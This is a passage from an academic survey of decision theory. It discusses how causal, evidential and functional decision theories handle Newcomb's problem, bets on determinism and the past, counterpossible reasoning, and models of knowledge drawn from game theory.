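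A harder problem is that the hitchhiker may draw conclusions from the input. If she knows that she never pays and she seems to be in town, she has excellent evidence that the driver is not perfect. Leong allows for this, since the hitchhiker's model of the world could be wrong. But she is then responding to a driver she believes to be fallible, which the method was meant to avoid.

### An agent who already knows what she will do

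A hitchhiker who is in town and certain that the driver predicts perfectly can deduce that she will pay. She therefore assigns probability zero to refusing, although she has not yet acted. The same problem can arise without a predictor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. A sufficiently accurate description of the two gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, so EDT cannot evaluate those actions.

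The computer scientist Lê Nguyên Hoang reaches the same conclusion by dividing the agent in two. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang 2020), the agent Alice consists of Emma, who forms beliefs by the laws of probability, and Dan, who makes decisions. Emma compares Dan's options by calculating the expected reward given each one. If she is certain that Dan will choose X, the expected reward given any alternative Y is undefined, and Hoang concludes that comparing X with Y is nonsensical.

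If the agent has a little doubt, the conditional probabilities are defined again, but they may be the wrong ones to base a decision on. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, nearly all the probability she gives to taking the $100 comes from cases where a ray has struck her. Given that she takes the $100, she expects to be $900 poorer, so under EDT she takes the $1 and confirms her original belief. The conditional probability accurately describes how she might come to take the $100, but not what she would gain by choosing it.

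Hoang assumes from then on that Emma gives every option some positive probability, and proves that this does not guarantee good decisions. A decision is "counterfactually bad" if Emma expects a lower reward from it than from some alternative. According to Theorem 1, there is a decision problem with n options in which any Emma who meets this assumption must assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to Dan making a counterfactually bad decision.

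In the proof, Dan must choose one of n opaque boxes. A predictor called Omega has the same evidence and starting probabilities as Emma, so Omega can calculate how likely she thinks Dan is to choose each box. These n probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no greater than 1/n. Omega puts the reward in the first box for which this is true. Emma can work out which box that is, and she knows that every other choice is bad, but she thinks Dan has at most a 1/n chance of choosing the box with the reward. With two boxes, if she thinks Dan is 70% likely to take box 1, the reward is in box 2 and she is 70% confident that he will get nothing. With 100 boxes, she is at least 99% confident that he will get nothing.

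Emma cannot escape by telling Dan where the reward is. If she expected him to listen, she would give that box a high probability, and Omega would have put the reward somewhere else. Hoang infers that choosing the counterfactually best option is a property of some decisions, not an algorithm that an agent can follow in every problem. The theorem has little bearing on the choice between one box and two, because Omega here reacts to Emma's confidence, whereas Newcomb's predictor reacts to a forecast of the choice itself.

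### Replacing the cause of the act

Causal theorists can define the alternatives without dividing by the probability of an act. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equation models, in which each equation determines one variable from its causes. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory influences both her act and the prediction, but her act does not influence the prediction. Replacing the equation for her act with "one box", and leaving the other equations unchanged, gives what would happen if she took one box. The answer is well defined before she acts, even if she is certain to take both boxes.

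Sjölander sees a "touch of circularity" in conditioning on the act, since the calculation presupposes the act it is supposed to determine. He resolves this by pointing out that the agent's model of the situation precedes and causes the act. That removes the circularity, but it does not supply a value where the probability is zero.

Starting from W22, the deletion leads to W12, where the box is still empty. W12 is consistent with the predictor's infallibility if that means only that the original equations always make the prediction match the act, because the agent reached W12 by replacing one of those equations. W12 remains impossible if infallibility means that the predictor would be right even about acts forced on her from outside the model.

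Yudkowsky and Soares think the deletion itself is the mistake. They imagine Carl, who follows CDT, leaving a perfect predictor with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, Carl says he would have left with nothing. His answer describes a perfect predictor who errs exactly when he acts differently. A causal theorist can reply that Carl doesn't believe the predictor would ever err. He uses W12 to separate what his act contributes from what was already in the box, as an engineer might calculate the load on a bridge without one of its cables even though nobody will ever remove it. But this reply works only if that contribution should guide Carl's choice, which is what the two sides disagreed about originally.

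### Supposing that a function has a different output

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is meant to keep the prediction consistent with the choice. An FDT agent regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. She asks what would happen if this function had a different output. A good predictor has in effect worked out the same function, so the prediction changes along with the act.

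Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators that both add 6288 and 1048. If both work properly, both display 7336, although neither influences the other. Imagining that the agent's act changes while the prediction stays the same is like imagining that one working calculator displays 3159 while the sum remains 7336. An FDT agent facing an infallible Newcomb predictor therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. In the desert, she compares losing $1,000 if her function returns "pay" with being left to die by the driver if it returns "refuse", so she pays. She would also leave the $1,000 behind if Newcomb's boxes were transparent.

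One of the agent's two suppositions is mathematically false. If the function returns "one box" for a given input, it does so in every possible world, just as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336 in every one. "If it returned 'two boxes', the opaque box would be empty" is then a counterpossible, a counterfactual with an impossible if-clause. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They are somewhat reassured that mathematicians reason fluently about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be contradictory. The comparison is fair while the agent is undecided, but it is weaker once she knows her function's output, because a mathematician who has refuted a conjecture no longer treats it as possible.

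Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, notes that mathematicians also use impossible suppositions in a less helpful way. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. In such proofs, they accept "if A were so, B would be so" whenever B follows from A. If FDT's impossible suppositions work like that, everything follows from them. If FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

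Schwarz's main point is that FDT does not need the mathematical falsehood. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That statement is contingent, since there are possible agents who choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but Schwarz does not see why that should matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that the predictor studied her actual function, so to keep the prediction matched to her act she must imagine that studying this function led the predictor to forecast the behaviour of another one, which is again an impossible supposition. This argument is persuasive only if she imagines switching functions after the predictor has finished. If she imagines having always been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have studied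 that agent and forecast her choice correctly, so she isn't supposing anything impossible.

The two suppositions differ when the same function operates in places that have no connection with the agent. If a stranger in a distant galaxy happens to compute her function, the stranger chooses differently under the supposition that the function has a different output, but not under the supposition that the agent is a different kind of person. FDT uses the first supposition, and Schwarz thinks its wider reach counts against the theory. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have existed. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so under FDT he should have children. If he supposed only that he himself was the kind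 of man who has no children, his father's choice would stay the same.

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek traces the impossibility to a rigid reading of "my decision algorithm." On that reading, the phrase refers to the function the agent actually uses, which could not have a different output. The phrase can also refer, in each world, to whatever function she uses there. "My decision algorithm recommends one box" is then true in some possible worlds and false in others, and FDT still recommends one-boxing. The rigid reading matters only for an agent who is certain which function she uses and would remain certain while supposing that its output was different. Few people know themselves that well, but an artificial agent that can read its own source code might.

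Kocurek surveys several accounts of counterpossibles that could apply to such an agent. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones and look for the nearest in the usual way. Others extend causal models with variables for mathematical facts. On Kocurek's own account, the reasoner temporarily reinterprets her words, so that a supposition that cannot be true under their ordinary meanings comes out true under others. None of these accounts makes every counterpossible true, so they block the explosion that Schwarz fears.

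Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities would stay coherent under such a supposition. The agent would presumably remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes, and the laws of probability forbid that combination. Kocurek answers that these laws use "not" and "and" as the theorist understands them, but the agent may understand those words differently while supposing. She can therefore give probability 1 to a sentence she writes as "A and not A" without violating the theorist's laws.

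This restores coherence, but FDT also requires an account of how much the prediction would change if the function's output did. Kocurek grants that context must determine which reinterpretations are reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a diagram showing which facts depend on her function, and they describe finding such dependencies from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In Newcomb's problem, the diagram already includes the assumption that the prediction changes with the function's output. The theory of counterpossibles provides no argument for that assumption to an opponent who doubts it.

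In Sjölander's model, one can make a contingent supposition by replacing the equation for the agent's decision theory and leaving the equation for her act in place. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if she follows CDT, minus that probability if she follows EDT. With the usual prizes and a predictor accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, EDT agents do better on average than CDT agents whenever Δ is above 0.001, and much better if the agent's theory completely determines the prediction. Sjölander offers this comparison as a standard for a policy-maker who can influence how a population decides. It does not show that someone already standing in front of the boxes should evaluate her act in the same way.

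### Doing without impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor, who works on the theory of rational agents, rejects impossible suppositions altogether. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A always returns X. To claim that it could have taken action Y, the robot seems to need a world in which A returns Y, but no such world is coherent. Taylor offers two ways to resolve this problem.

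One way to avoid supposing a wrong prediction is to deny that there are facts about what would have happened. While an agent is undecided, she can instead use material conditionals, which are false only when the if-clause is true and the other clause is false. From the description of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, she can prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and "if I take both, I get $1,000". She then takes one box without describing a world where the prediction is wrong. Once she knows what she will do, the conditional about the other option is trivially true whatever payoff it states, because its if-clause is false. She therefore has to compare the options before she knows which one she will take.

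That requirement is difficult to enforce. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent must choose between $5 and $10. If it becomes certain that it will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true, because its if-clause is false. The agent may then take the $5 because of that conditional, which makes the original certainty correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports that neither using probabilities nor forcing the agent to occasionally try each option makes its choices reliably reasonable. The problem looks easy to an outside observer, who can replace one agent with another, but the agent cannot do the same because the description it reasons from already includes itself.

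Taylor's other proposal makes the source code depend on the policy, meaning the agent's complete plan for responding to observations. The same code cannot produce two different policies, so if the robot had taken action Y, it would have had different code, B, and would have read B when it inspected itself. Its programmers would have written B, for reasons that arose even earlier. This makes the supposed world consistent but requires its past to differ from the actual past, as in Leong's account of one-boxing.

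Supposing a different past may change things that should stay fixed. For example, a robot has learned from long experience that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. The most plausible worlds in which someone programmed it to turn right after that experience might be strange ones where turning right yields 100. If the robot judges the right turn by those worlds, it will turn right and get 5. The cosmic-ray agent makes a similar mistake by judging an option by the unusual circumstances in which she would take it. Taylor acknowledges that the proposal is unfinished but thinks it is more promising than any theory of incoherent worlds.

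### Which suppositions survive

Suppose again that W22 is actual, the predictor is infallible and the agent considers taking one box.

| Repair | What she supposes | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Small error rate | the predictor can occasionally be wrong | W12 becomes possible, in a slightly different problem |
| Impossible input | she receives certain information | her response, with no world attached |
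| Causal intervention | something replaces the cause of her act | W12 |
| FDT | her actual function has a different output | W11, given a theory of counterpossibles |
| Schwarz's alternative | she is the kind of agent who takes one box | W11 |
| Material conditionals | nothing contrary to fact, while she is undecided | W11, until she knows her choice |
| Policy-dependent source code | she has different code and a different past | W11, if the rest of the world stays similar |

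A two-boxer who wants to use W12 must therefore change the problem slightly or intervene on the act, and either way she must admit that she is using a world she knows she is not in. A one-boxer does not need to suppose that the predictor errs, but that does not show that W11 is the right world to consult when the actual box is empty. She also does not need to suppose a mathematical impossibility to reach W11, unless she is certain which function she uses and holds it fixed.

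## When the laws of nature do the predicting

Anyone who accepts determinism already believes in something similar to an infallible predictor. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settles what happens at every other time. If it is true, the distant past and the laws settle whether the agent takes one box or two, and she chooses differently only in worlds where the past was different or the actual laws are violated.

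Causal decision theorists tell an agent to hold fixed whatever she cannot influence, which seems to include both the past and the laws of nature. But as Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism*, the past and the laws together entail what she will do. If she holds both fixed, no possible world is left in which she chooses differently.

### A bet that is sure to lose

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed turns this problem into a bet that other writers call Betting on the Past. The agent is certain that determinism is true, and she can raise or lower her hand. Her payoff depends on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she now lowers her hand.

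| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If she lowers her hand, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. She can work all this out before she chooses.

Under CDT, she should still raise her hand. P depends on the state of the world millions of years ago, which she cannot affect, so she uses the same probability p for P whichever act she is evaluating:

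CDT value of raising = p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = 11p − 1

CDT value of lowering = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is worth $9 more than lowering it, whatever the value of p. Under EDT, P has probability 0 if she raises her hand and 1 if she lowers it, so raising is worth −$1 and lowering is worth $1.

CDT goes wrong here because it gives weight to two outcomes that the agent knows will not occur, winning $10 and losing $10. Ahmed argues that causal theorists can't delete these outcomes from the table, because their theory commits them to keeping both. While the agent is undecided, she gives P some probability, and CDT requires her to use that same probability when she supposes that she raises her hand. Ahmed adds that raising her hand amounts to a bet at ten to one that the laws of nature will fail within the next five minutes, although she is certain that they won't.

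The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. Someone who has raised her hand and lost $1 can defend herself as two-boxers usually do, by saying that lowering it would have cost her $10. Ahmed thinks his case is more damaging to CDT for two reasons. First, many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor cannot err, but everyone he asked about the bet, in seminars and in pubs, preferred to lower their hand. Second, many sensible people believe in determinism, while hardly anyone believes in supernatural predictors.

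A causal theorist could reply that CDT applies only to people whose choices are not determined. Ahmed therefore describes a version with laws of chance, in which the relevant fact about the past matches the act with only 80% probability. Raising a hand now wins $3 or loses $1, and lowering it wins $1 or loses $3. On average, people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents, yet the CDT value of raising is $2 higher.

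### What "actual" does in the bet

P refers to the laws "of the actual world", and Ahmed makes this description rigid. Suppose the agent in fact lowers her hand, so P is true. On Lewis's account, the nearest world where she raises it shares our past until a small violation of the actual laws just before she moves. That world has the same ancient state as ours, which together with our laws still implies that she lowers her hand. So P is true there even though she raises her hand, and she would win $10.

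Replacing P with P*, which refers to the laws of whichever world she is in, removes the guaranteed $9 advantage. A world's laws are true in that world, so in a world where she raises her hand, the laws and the past cannot imply that she lowers it. P* is therefore false in every world where she raises her hand, and raising it costs her $1 whatever the actual world is like. P and P* have the same truth value in the actual world, so the two bets would always pay her the same amount. They differ only in non-actual worlds, but CDT uses those worlds to compare her options.

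### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses two cases to prove that a very wide range of theories cannot give causal theorists everything they want. This challenges the hope that a better way of supposing an act would remove the difficulty.

In the first case, the agent thinks a deterministic theory D is more than 50% likely to be true. She raises her hand to affirm D or keeps it down to deny D, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should affirm it. In the second case, she badly wants a proposition H to be true. H says that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, implies that she raises her hand. She also slightly prefers to keep her hand down. She cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so the usual argument for two-boxing implies that she should keep her hand down. The truth of H corresponds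 to the million in Newcomb's problem, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking the extra $1,000.

Elga calls a theory "suppositional" if it values an act by averaging the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities for them on the supposition that she performs the act. EDT and the main versions of CDT are all suppositional, but they differ in how supposing an act changes her probabilities.

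If D is true, then H is true exactly when she raises her hand. That leaves three possibilities on each supposition:

| Supposition | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| She keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Affirming D is right with probability a, and denying it is right with probability d + f, so the first verdict requires a > d + f. The second verdict requires keeping her hand down to be better however much more she wants H than to keep it down. That holds only if H is at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down as on the supposition that she raises it, so d ≥ a + b. Together these inequalities give d > d + f + b, which is impossible because f and b are probabilities and cannot be negative. So no suppositional theory yields both verdicts.

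For example, suppose she remains 90% confident of D whichever act she supposes. H is then at least 90% probable if she raises her hand and at most 10% probable if she doesn't, so she is treating the state of the world in 1900 as depending on whether she raises her hand. If she instead gives H the same probability on both suppositions, her confidence in D must be 50% or lower on at least one of them.

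The proof assumes that the agent has the same initial probabilities in both cases, supposes acts by the same method in both, and considers only possible worlds. Elga, a causal decision theorist, sees workable ways to reject either verdict or to give up suppositional theories, but thinks they all have serious drawbacks. A causal theorist could still take both boxes from an ordinary predictor while letting the microscopic past vary and accepting the wrong-looking verdict in the second case because its agent has such eccentric wishes.

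### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, rejects the assumption that the agent acts on the same probabilities in both cases. She treats the laws as a predictor. The agent is fairly sure that the predictor is D but doesn't know what D predicts about her hand, because she doesn't know the state of the world in 1900 in enough detail. As she becomes more confident that she will raise her hand, she becomes more confident that D predicted it.

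Fusco illustrates this with a predictor who left either $10 in Hoboken or $15 in Secaucus, depending on where she expected the agent to go. If the agent is 75% confident that she will go to Hoboken, the CDT values are $7.50 for Hoboken and $3.75 for Secaucus. If she becomes certain that she is going to Secaucus, the values change to $0 for Hoboken and $15 for Secaucus. Whichever town the agent sets out for, going there will look better to her than the alternative by the time she arrives.

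In Elga's first case, the agent can become confident that she will raise her hand, and in the second that she will keep it down. Because she acts on different probabilities in the two cases, Elga's inequalities no longer apply to the same probabilities. If she faces both cases at once, the payoffs add up, and keeping her hand down is no longer better in every column of the payoff table unless the small bonus for doing so is larger than the prize for being right about D. CDT therefore need not recommend two-boxing in the combined case.

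Fusco's approach does not change the result in ordinary Newcomb's problem. As an agent leans towards two-boxing, she becomes less confident that the million is in the box, but two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. For the same reason, the approach does not help with Ahmed's bet, where raising stays $9 ahead however her confidence changes.

Fusco also declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted differently, and Elga's first case seems to depend on the answer. Suppose D is true and the agent affirms it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied it, D would have been false and her denial correct. So denying D is at least as good as affirming it, however confident she is that she will raise her hand. To reach the obvious verdict, she has to hold the laws fixed, but then she needs a reason to hold the past fixed instead in the second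 case.

James Joyce, another causal theorist, defends CDT differently. He argues that if D is true, the agent has only one real option and no decision to make, so she should evaluate her options on the assumption that D is false. Kment replies with a bet on determinism. One option pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise, while the other loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, even an agent who is almost certain of determinism should take the second option, because it pays $1 more if determinism is false.

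### Impossible worlds and rigid laws

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) offer two ways to repair causal decision theory for bets on the laws. In their example, a scientist who cares only about the truth is almost certain of a deterministic theory L and must either endorse or deny it at the end of a paper. As in Elga's first case, Lewis's account makes denial at least as good as endorsement, because denying L would require L to be false.

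The first repair adds impossible worlds. Suppose that the past and L imply that the scientist endorses L. The nearest world where she denies L can then be an impossible one with the same past and laws, so her denial is wrong there. To prevent everything from being true in that world, Williamson and Sandgren count a world as more distant the more impossibilities it contains. The only impossibility in the nearest one is that she denies L when the past and the laws require her to endorse it.

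Schwarz had considered a similar proposal but was unsure how to assign values to contradictory outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren value an impossible world by the outcome that holds there. That works in this example because the scientist cares only about whether she is right, and that is settled in the impossible world.

The second repair uses only possible worlds and interprets the scientist as making a claim about the actual laws. Let L@ mean "the actual world is one where L is true". If L@ is true, the nearest world where she denies it still contains a violation of L, but L@ remains true there because it is about our world, so her denial would be wrong. Williamson and Sandgren find this reading natural, since scientists who debate the laws want to know about this world, not a nearby one where they act differently.

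Rigid reference lets CDT give the right answer when the bet is on the laws, but it also makes CDT fail in Ahmed's bet, where it keeps P true in a world where the agent raises her hand. Williamson and Sandgren accept that Ahmed's case is a counterexample to standard CDT. They describe a simpler one, in which a bet costs the agent $10 if she actually takes it and pays her $100 if she actually doesn't. Declining the bet pays nothing. If she is 90% confident that she will decline, the CDT value of taking the bet is 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $10 = $89, but anyone who takes it loses $10. The mistake is to evaluate taking the bet using her 90% confidence that she actually won't take it.

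They therefore add another rule, which they call Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent ignores any combination of an act and a state of the world that she knows would violate the actual laws, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1. In Ahmed's bet, this leaves a loss of $1 for raising and a win of $1 for lowering. In ordinary Newcomb's problem, a wrong prediction violates no law she knows of, so she should still take both boxes. If she knew that the laws guaranteed a correct prediction, she would have to ignore W12 and W21, where the prediction is wrong, and she should take one box.

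Kment objects that the rule fails when the agent can win in more than one way. In his example, someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40% chance of heads. Raising her hand wins the agent $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Given determinism, P is false if she raises her hand and true if she lowers it, so she wins 40% of the time by raising it and 60% of the time by lowering it. But winning and losing are each compatible with the laws whichever act she performs, so the selective rule excludes neither outcome, and raising comes out 40 cents ahead.

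### Kment's unaffected facts

Kment's own rule holds fixed every fact that the agent's decision does not causally affect. Under determinism, there is no possible world where all those facts hold and she performs an act that she will not actually perform. He therefore adds that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts. If raising her hand is compatible with the actual past and the actual laws, determinism implies that she will raise it. P is then false and she loses $1. By the same reasoning, she wins $1 if she lowers it. In the coin example, raising her hand is worth 40 cents and lowering it is worth 60 cents.

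The rule agrees with EDT if the agent is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, and with CDT if she is certain that they don't. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the box contains the million.

| What she is certain of | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice is determined | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Her choice is not determined | $500,000 | $501,000 |

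She should therefore take one box in the first case and two in the second. Kment considers the objection that this change is too abrupt. If she is certain that the past fixed a 99.99% chance of one choice or the other, she should take both boxes, but if she is certain that the past completely determined her choice, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing. He replies that the jump is unsurprising because the probabilities she should use also jump. With a 99.99% chance, she learns nothing new by assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the unaffected facts, but under determinism she can infer from that assumption that she will take one box.

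When an agent is unsure whether determinism is true, Kment's rule averages the two kinds of value. Suppose she gives determinism a probability of 1% and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. One-boxing is then worth about $502,500 and two-boxing about $498,500. With the other figures unchanged, she should take one box if she gives determinism a probability above roughly 0.2%. Many self-described two-boxers would find it hard to be about 99.8% sure that determinism is false.

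The rule also seems to leave part of Ahmed's challenge unanswered. In his version with laws of chance, the past is compatible with both acts. Kment's rule therefore agrees with CDT that the agent should raise her hand, although people who do so lose 20 cents on average.

### Gallow's counterfactuals

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tries to keep both the past and the laws fixed. In a deterministic world, it seems that if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been violated, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same, and something else would have been different. These three claims are inconsistent if we accept the principle that when Q and R would both be true on some supposition, and together necessitate S, S would also be true on that supposition.

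Most theories of counterfactuals include this principle, so they are incompatible with one of the other claims. Lewis allows small violations of the laws, while the philosopher Cian Dorr lets the initial conditions vary. Gallow keeps both fixed and gives up the principle instead. An agent who lowers her hand can then say that if she had raised it, the past and the laws would have been the same. She need not conclude that she would still have lowered it, even though the past and the laws together necessitate that she lowers it.

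He tests the other views with a pair of bets for an agent who is certain of determinism. In the first, she is also certain that nothing will ever violate the laws. Option A pays $10 if nothing does and $0 otherwise, and option B pays $1 if nothing does and $11 otherwise. She should clearly choose A. But if acting differently would violate a law, CDT favours B. If she is going to take A, she expects $10 and thinks that B would have paid $11. If she is going to take B, she expects $1 and thinks that A would have paid nothing. The second bet has the same payoffs but concerns the initial conditions, which she knows. Theories like Dorr's have the same problem with this bet. If neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different, A pays $10 and B pays $1 in both bets.

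In ordinary Newcomb's problem, Gallow's counterfactuals support two-boxing because they hold fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence, including the contents of the opaque box. Ahmed's original bet is harder for this approach. P depends only on the ancient state of the world, and if we hold that state fixed, and P with it, the agent again does $9 better by raising her hand. A causal theorist who rejects the principle about consequences could deny that P must stay fixed too, but would then need a rule for which consequences carry over into a supposition.

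### Whether "hold actuality fixed" is well defined

The agent cannot hold every actual fact fixed, because one of those facts is her choice. A sentence beginning with "actually" can be true in every world she might suppose and still depend on that choice. Lampert and Merlussi (2020), in *Counterfactuals, Counteractuals, and Free Choice*, give the example of Nina, who raises her hand. "Actually, Nina raises her hand" is then true in every possible world, so on the standard account nothing she could have done would have made it false. Lampert and Merlussi argue that its truth is still up to her, since it is true only because she raised her hand.

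"Hold fixed everything you cannot influence" is more precise, but under determinism no possible world satisfies it for an act the agent won't perform. She needs a further rule for whether to change the past, change the laws, or allow impossible worlds. "Hold fixed the sum actually in the opaque box" is much clearer, because if the predictor can err, there is a possible world for each choice in which the box contains that sum. If determinism is true, a world in which she chooses differently must also differ in its microscopic past or its laws, but in either case two-boxing still yields $1,000 more.

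Ahmed could agree that this instruction is clear and still think it is the wrong one. He argues that CDT ranks acts by how they perform across a neighbourhood of worlds, when the agent should care only about the actual one. But the actual world contains only one of the acts available to her, so she cannot compare two acts by looking only at that world. Ahmed's agent instead asks what the actual world must be like if she raises her hand, and what it must be like if she lowers it. The two-boxer asks what would happen if she changed her act and left the contents of the box as they actually are. Both are reasoning about the actual world, but only Ahmed's agent treats her act as evidence about its past.

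## Modelling what the agent knows after the prediction is made

The agent's act can be evidence about the past only if she is uncertain about it. A model of her knowledge must therefore allow for both a full and an empty box. It must also include the worlds she uses to compare her options, even if she is certain that she is not in some of them.

### Worlds, probabilities and suppositions

The model begins with a list of the worlds the agent cannot rule out. If the predictor can err, the list contains W11, W12, W21 and W22. The box has definite contents in all four worlds, so she knows that it has definite contents, but it is full in only two, so she doesn't know whether it is full. If the predictor worked by running a copy of her, she might have to add worlds in which she is the copy.

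She also needs a probability for each world. Let a be her probability that she will take one box, and let R be the predictor's accuracy, which is the same for both choices.

| World | Probability | If R = 0.9 and a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| W11 | a × R | 0.45 |
| W12 | a × (1 − R) | 0.05 |
| W21 | (1 − a) × (1 − R) | 0.05 |
| W22 | (1 − a) × R | 0.45 |

Finally, the model needs a rule for supposing an act. Like Fourny's function f, the rule takes each world to one where the agent performs that act. The causal theorists' rule for one-boxing keeps the contents of the box fixed, so it takes W21 to W11 and W22 to W12. Gallow shows in *Decision and foreknowledge* that the main versions of CDT share this structure. They multiply the agent's probability for each world by the value of the world the rule takes it to, and add the results. With the probabilities in the last column, one-boxing is worth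 $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

A rule that makes the prediction match the supposed act whenever that act differs from the agent's actual one gives an expected payoff of $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. Both calculations use the same worlds and probabilities, so two people can agree completely about what the agent knows and still disagree about what she should do.

### Worlds she has ruled out

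If the predictor is certain to be right, W12 and W21 have probability zero, but the causal theorists' rule still leads to them. Gallow describes a simpler case with this feature. An agent must take either the left or the right box. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and she is certain the forecast is correct. Both boxes contain $100 if the forecast was "left" and $10 if it was "right".

The agent knows that she will either take the left box and find $100 or take the right box and find $10. Under EDT, the left box is worth $90 more. Under CDT, the boxes are worth the same, because they contain the same amount. If she is 60% confident that she will go left, CDT values each box at 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $10 = $64. The calculation for the right box includes a world where she takes it and finds $100, although she is certain that she is not in that world. This is consistent because her certainty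 is about which world she is in, while CDT evaluates what each act would achieve.

Gallow defends the CDT verdict by appealing to an informed friend, as Schwarz does for two-boxing. An agent who follows EDT would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right, and the friend, who sees the same sum in each, would think she was wasting money. Gallow says she mistakes control over what it is rational for her to believe about the boxes for control over what they contain. But a friend who sees $100 and trusts the forecast also knows that she will go left. The advice that she could get the $100 free from the right-hand box therefore relies on a world that both of them have ruled out, so it won't persuade someone who objects to using such worlds.

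Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, points out that deliberation often requires thinking about situations that the agent knows will never occur. His models rank the worlds an agent has ruled out. In one example, an agent believes that she is in world x, but if she learned that she was in y or z, she would believe that she was in y, so the model ranks y above z.

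Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem is certain that she will take both boxes and that the predictor expected this, so only W22 is left on her list. If she then found that she had taken only the opaque box, she would sensibly conclude that the predictor had foreseen it, so she ranks W11 above W12. But the causal theorists' rule leads from W22 to W12. A two-boxer can accept both the ranking and the rule, because the ranking describes what she would believe if she learned that she had taken one box, while the rule describes what would have happened if she had taken one.

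Stalnaker warns against confusing these two kinds of reasoning in games with three or more players. One player's choice may not influence a second player's, but a third player can still treat the first choice as evidence about the second.

The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole wrote that events with probability zero are irrelevant in decision problems, but that in games it matters what would happen if a player played differently. Stalnaker thinks this contrast is an accident of how people have formulated decision theory and game theory. Gallow's box example supports his view, because CDT uses worlds with probability zero to evaluate a single person's choice in it.

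### What players would know where play never arrives

Stalnaker also holds that decisions involving several agents need no special concept of rationality (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*). If he is right, game theorists' models of knowledge should also suit an agent who faces a predictor.

*Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* (Samet, 1993) uses a game between Alice and Bob. Alice can stop, which gives each of them 2, or let Bob move. Bob then chooses whether they each get 3 or 1. If Alice thinks Bob would foolishly choose 1, she stops, and Bob never moves.

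A standard model describes this situation with a single world and assigns Bob the strategy "choose 1". Samet objects that nothing else in the model supports that assignment. Bob's turn never comes, so "Bob chooses 1" and "Bob chooses 3" are both false. Irrational behaviour by Bob can't explain Alice's decision either, because he doesn't do anything.

In Samet's own models, a world records only what the players do, and their strategies depend on what they think they would know in other circumstances. Let P be a player's state of mind, meaning the set of worlds that the player cannot rule out, and let H be a hypothesis. A function T gives the state of mind T(P, H) that the player would have if H were true. It must satisfy two conditions:

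- T(P, H) contains at least one world where H is true.
- If P already contains a world where H is true, then T(P, H) = P.

"If H had been true, I would have known E" is then true when E holds in every world in T(P, H).

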